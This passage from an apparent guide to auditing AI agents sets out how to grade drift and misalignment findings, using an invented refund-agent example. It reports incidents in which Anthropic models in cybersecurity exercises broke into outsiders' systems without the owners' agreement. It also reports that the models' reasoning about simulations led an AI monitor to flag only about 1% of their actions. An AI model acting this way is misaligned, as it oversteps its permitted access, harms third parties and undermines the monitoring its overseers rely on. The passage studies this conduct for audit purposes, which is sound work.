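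Other tests supported the revised view. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each tool result on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems, but during the incident the model had clearly reached that conclusion about only 1%. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

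It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond its assigned exercise, so by the definitions used here, the incidents do not show goal drift. They involved misalignment of means, because the people responsible would have rejected how the models pursued the task.

When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier. An auditor testing whether the refund agent obeys a time limit should therefore put the limit in the system prompt, where it would normally be, rather than immediately before the decision.

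Judges should see the refund agent's actions before its explanations, because the explanations can bias their judgments. When an AI monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions, because mentions of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. Without the reasoning, it flagged about 50%.

The method has several limits. The reruns began partway through the original runs, so a model may have continued misbehavior that was already in its context. The edited evidence and simulated tool results could not reproduce the original conditions perfectly, and AI graders classified most of the outcomes. Answers to follow-up questions were even less reliable. For example, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers normally and in 27% when the researchers described the question as private. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed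 about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The company was also assessing its own models, though it arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate separately.

### Norms that need no recorded specification

None of the prompts in these incidents listed which systems were off limits, so Anthropic could not simply point to an instruction the models had broken. Its finding rested partly on general norms that would apply even if no record of the exercise survived, such as not breaking into outsiders' systems without permission and not risking serious harm to finish a task.

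Applying them still required some facts, such as whether the owners of these systems had agreed to take part. Breaking into a computer is the point of a cybersecurity exercise, so the behavior was wrong only because the owners had not agreed.

Cao and colleagues sort violations into four kinds. One is an explicit prohibition, which requires a written instruction. The others are:

- using data or tools for a purpose incompatible with the task
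- accessing data clearly beyond what the task needs
- taking a risky step, such as changing records, that a reasonable professional would confirm first

An auditor can apply these without a recorded policy, but still has to know what the task was, which the user's request often makes clear. For example, if a customer asks for a refund on boots, the agent doesn't need to read about their medical purchases.

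In the same study, an AI model searched data protection and cybersecurity laws in the EU, mainland China, Singapore and Hong Kong, and found relevant provisions for 2,525 of 3,911 possible violations (65%). This gives a rough idea of how far written law extends. Binding provisions covered 99.2% of the violations that involved excess data, 55.1% of those that went beyond the requested objective, 49.6% of those that carried on too long, and 35.2% of those that used tools beyond what the task permitted. A match does not establish that anyone broke the law, and other laws may apply.

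Such norms mostly protect other people from the agent. A refund agent would violate them by lying about a customer's rights, reading private records or deleting an account without asking. They do not determine how generous the agent's refunds should be.

### Four grades of finding

An audit report can give each disputed behavior one or more of the following findings. The refund agent's results are invented.

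| Finding | Evidence it requires | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| The behavior changed | Comparable inputs from two times, and a difference larger than the system's normal variation | Approvals of change-of-mind claims rose 10 points in July |
| It departs from the reconstructed intent | A reconstruction that rests on independent records and has passed its tests, and a departure under every version that the evidence allows | Payments on claims that every version of the limit would refuse |
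| It breaks a norm that holds regardless | The norm, its source, and the facts that make it apply | None for late refunds; a false statement to a customer about the returns policy would qualify |
| It cannot be determined | A list of the explanations that remain and of the evidence that would decide between them | Claims whose outcome depends on whether the 30 days began at purchase or delivery |

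Each of the first three grades can apply without the others. For the second finding, the auditor should also say whose intent it concerns and look for an unannounced decision.

To call a departure behavioral drift, the auditor needs evidence that the earlier behavior was closer to what the retailer wanted. That evidence exists for late claims, since the refund agent approved 8% of them in the first period and 24% in the second. If it had approved 24% all year, the auditor could report a departure but not drift.

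Goal drift and misalignment are claims about why the agent behaves as it does, so they need further evidence. For goal drift, the auditor has to rule out the other explanations, name the new goal, and show in reruns that the agent pursues it even where the assigned goal calls for something else. The auditor should also have evidence that the agent pursued the assigned goal earlier. For misalignment, the auditor has to show that the people responsible would reject the agent's goals or methods, and that the behavior persists once the agent has correct information and clear instructions.

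Based on the invented results, the refund agent meets neither standard. It applied the 30-day limit in 98% of reruns once the prompt stated the limit, so a model update and a vague prompt probably caused the departure.
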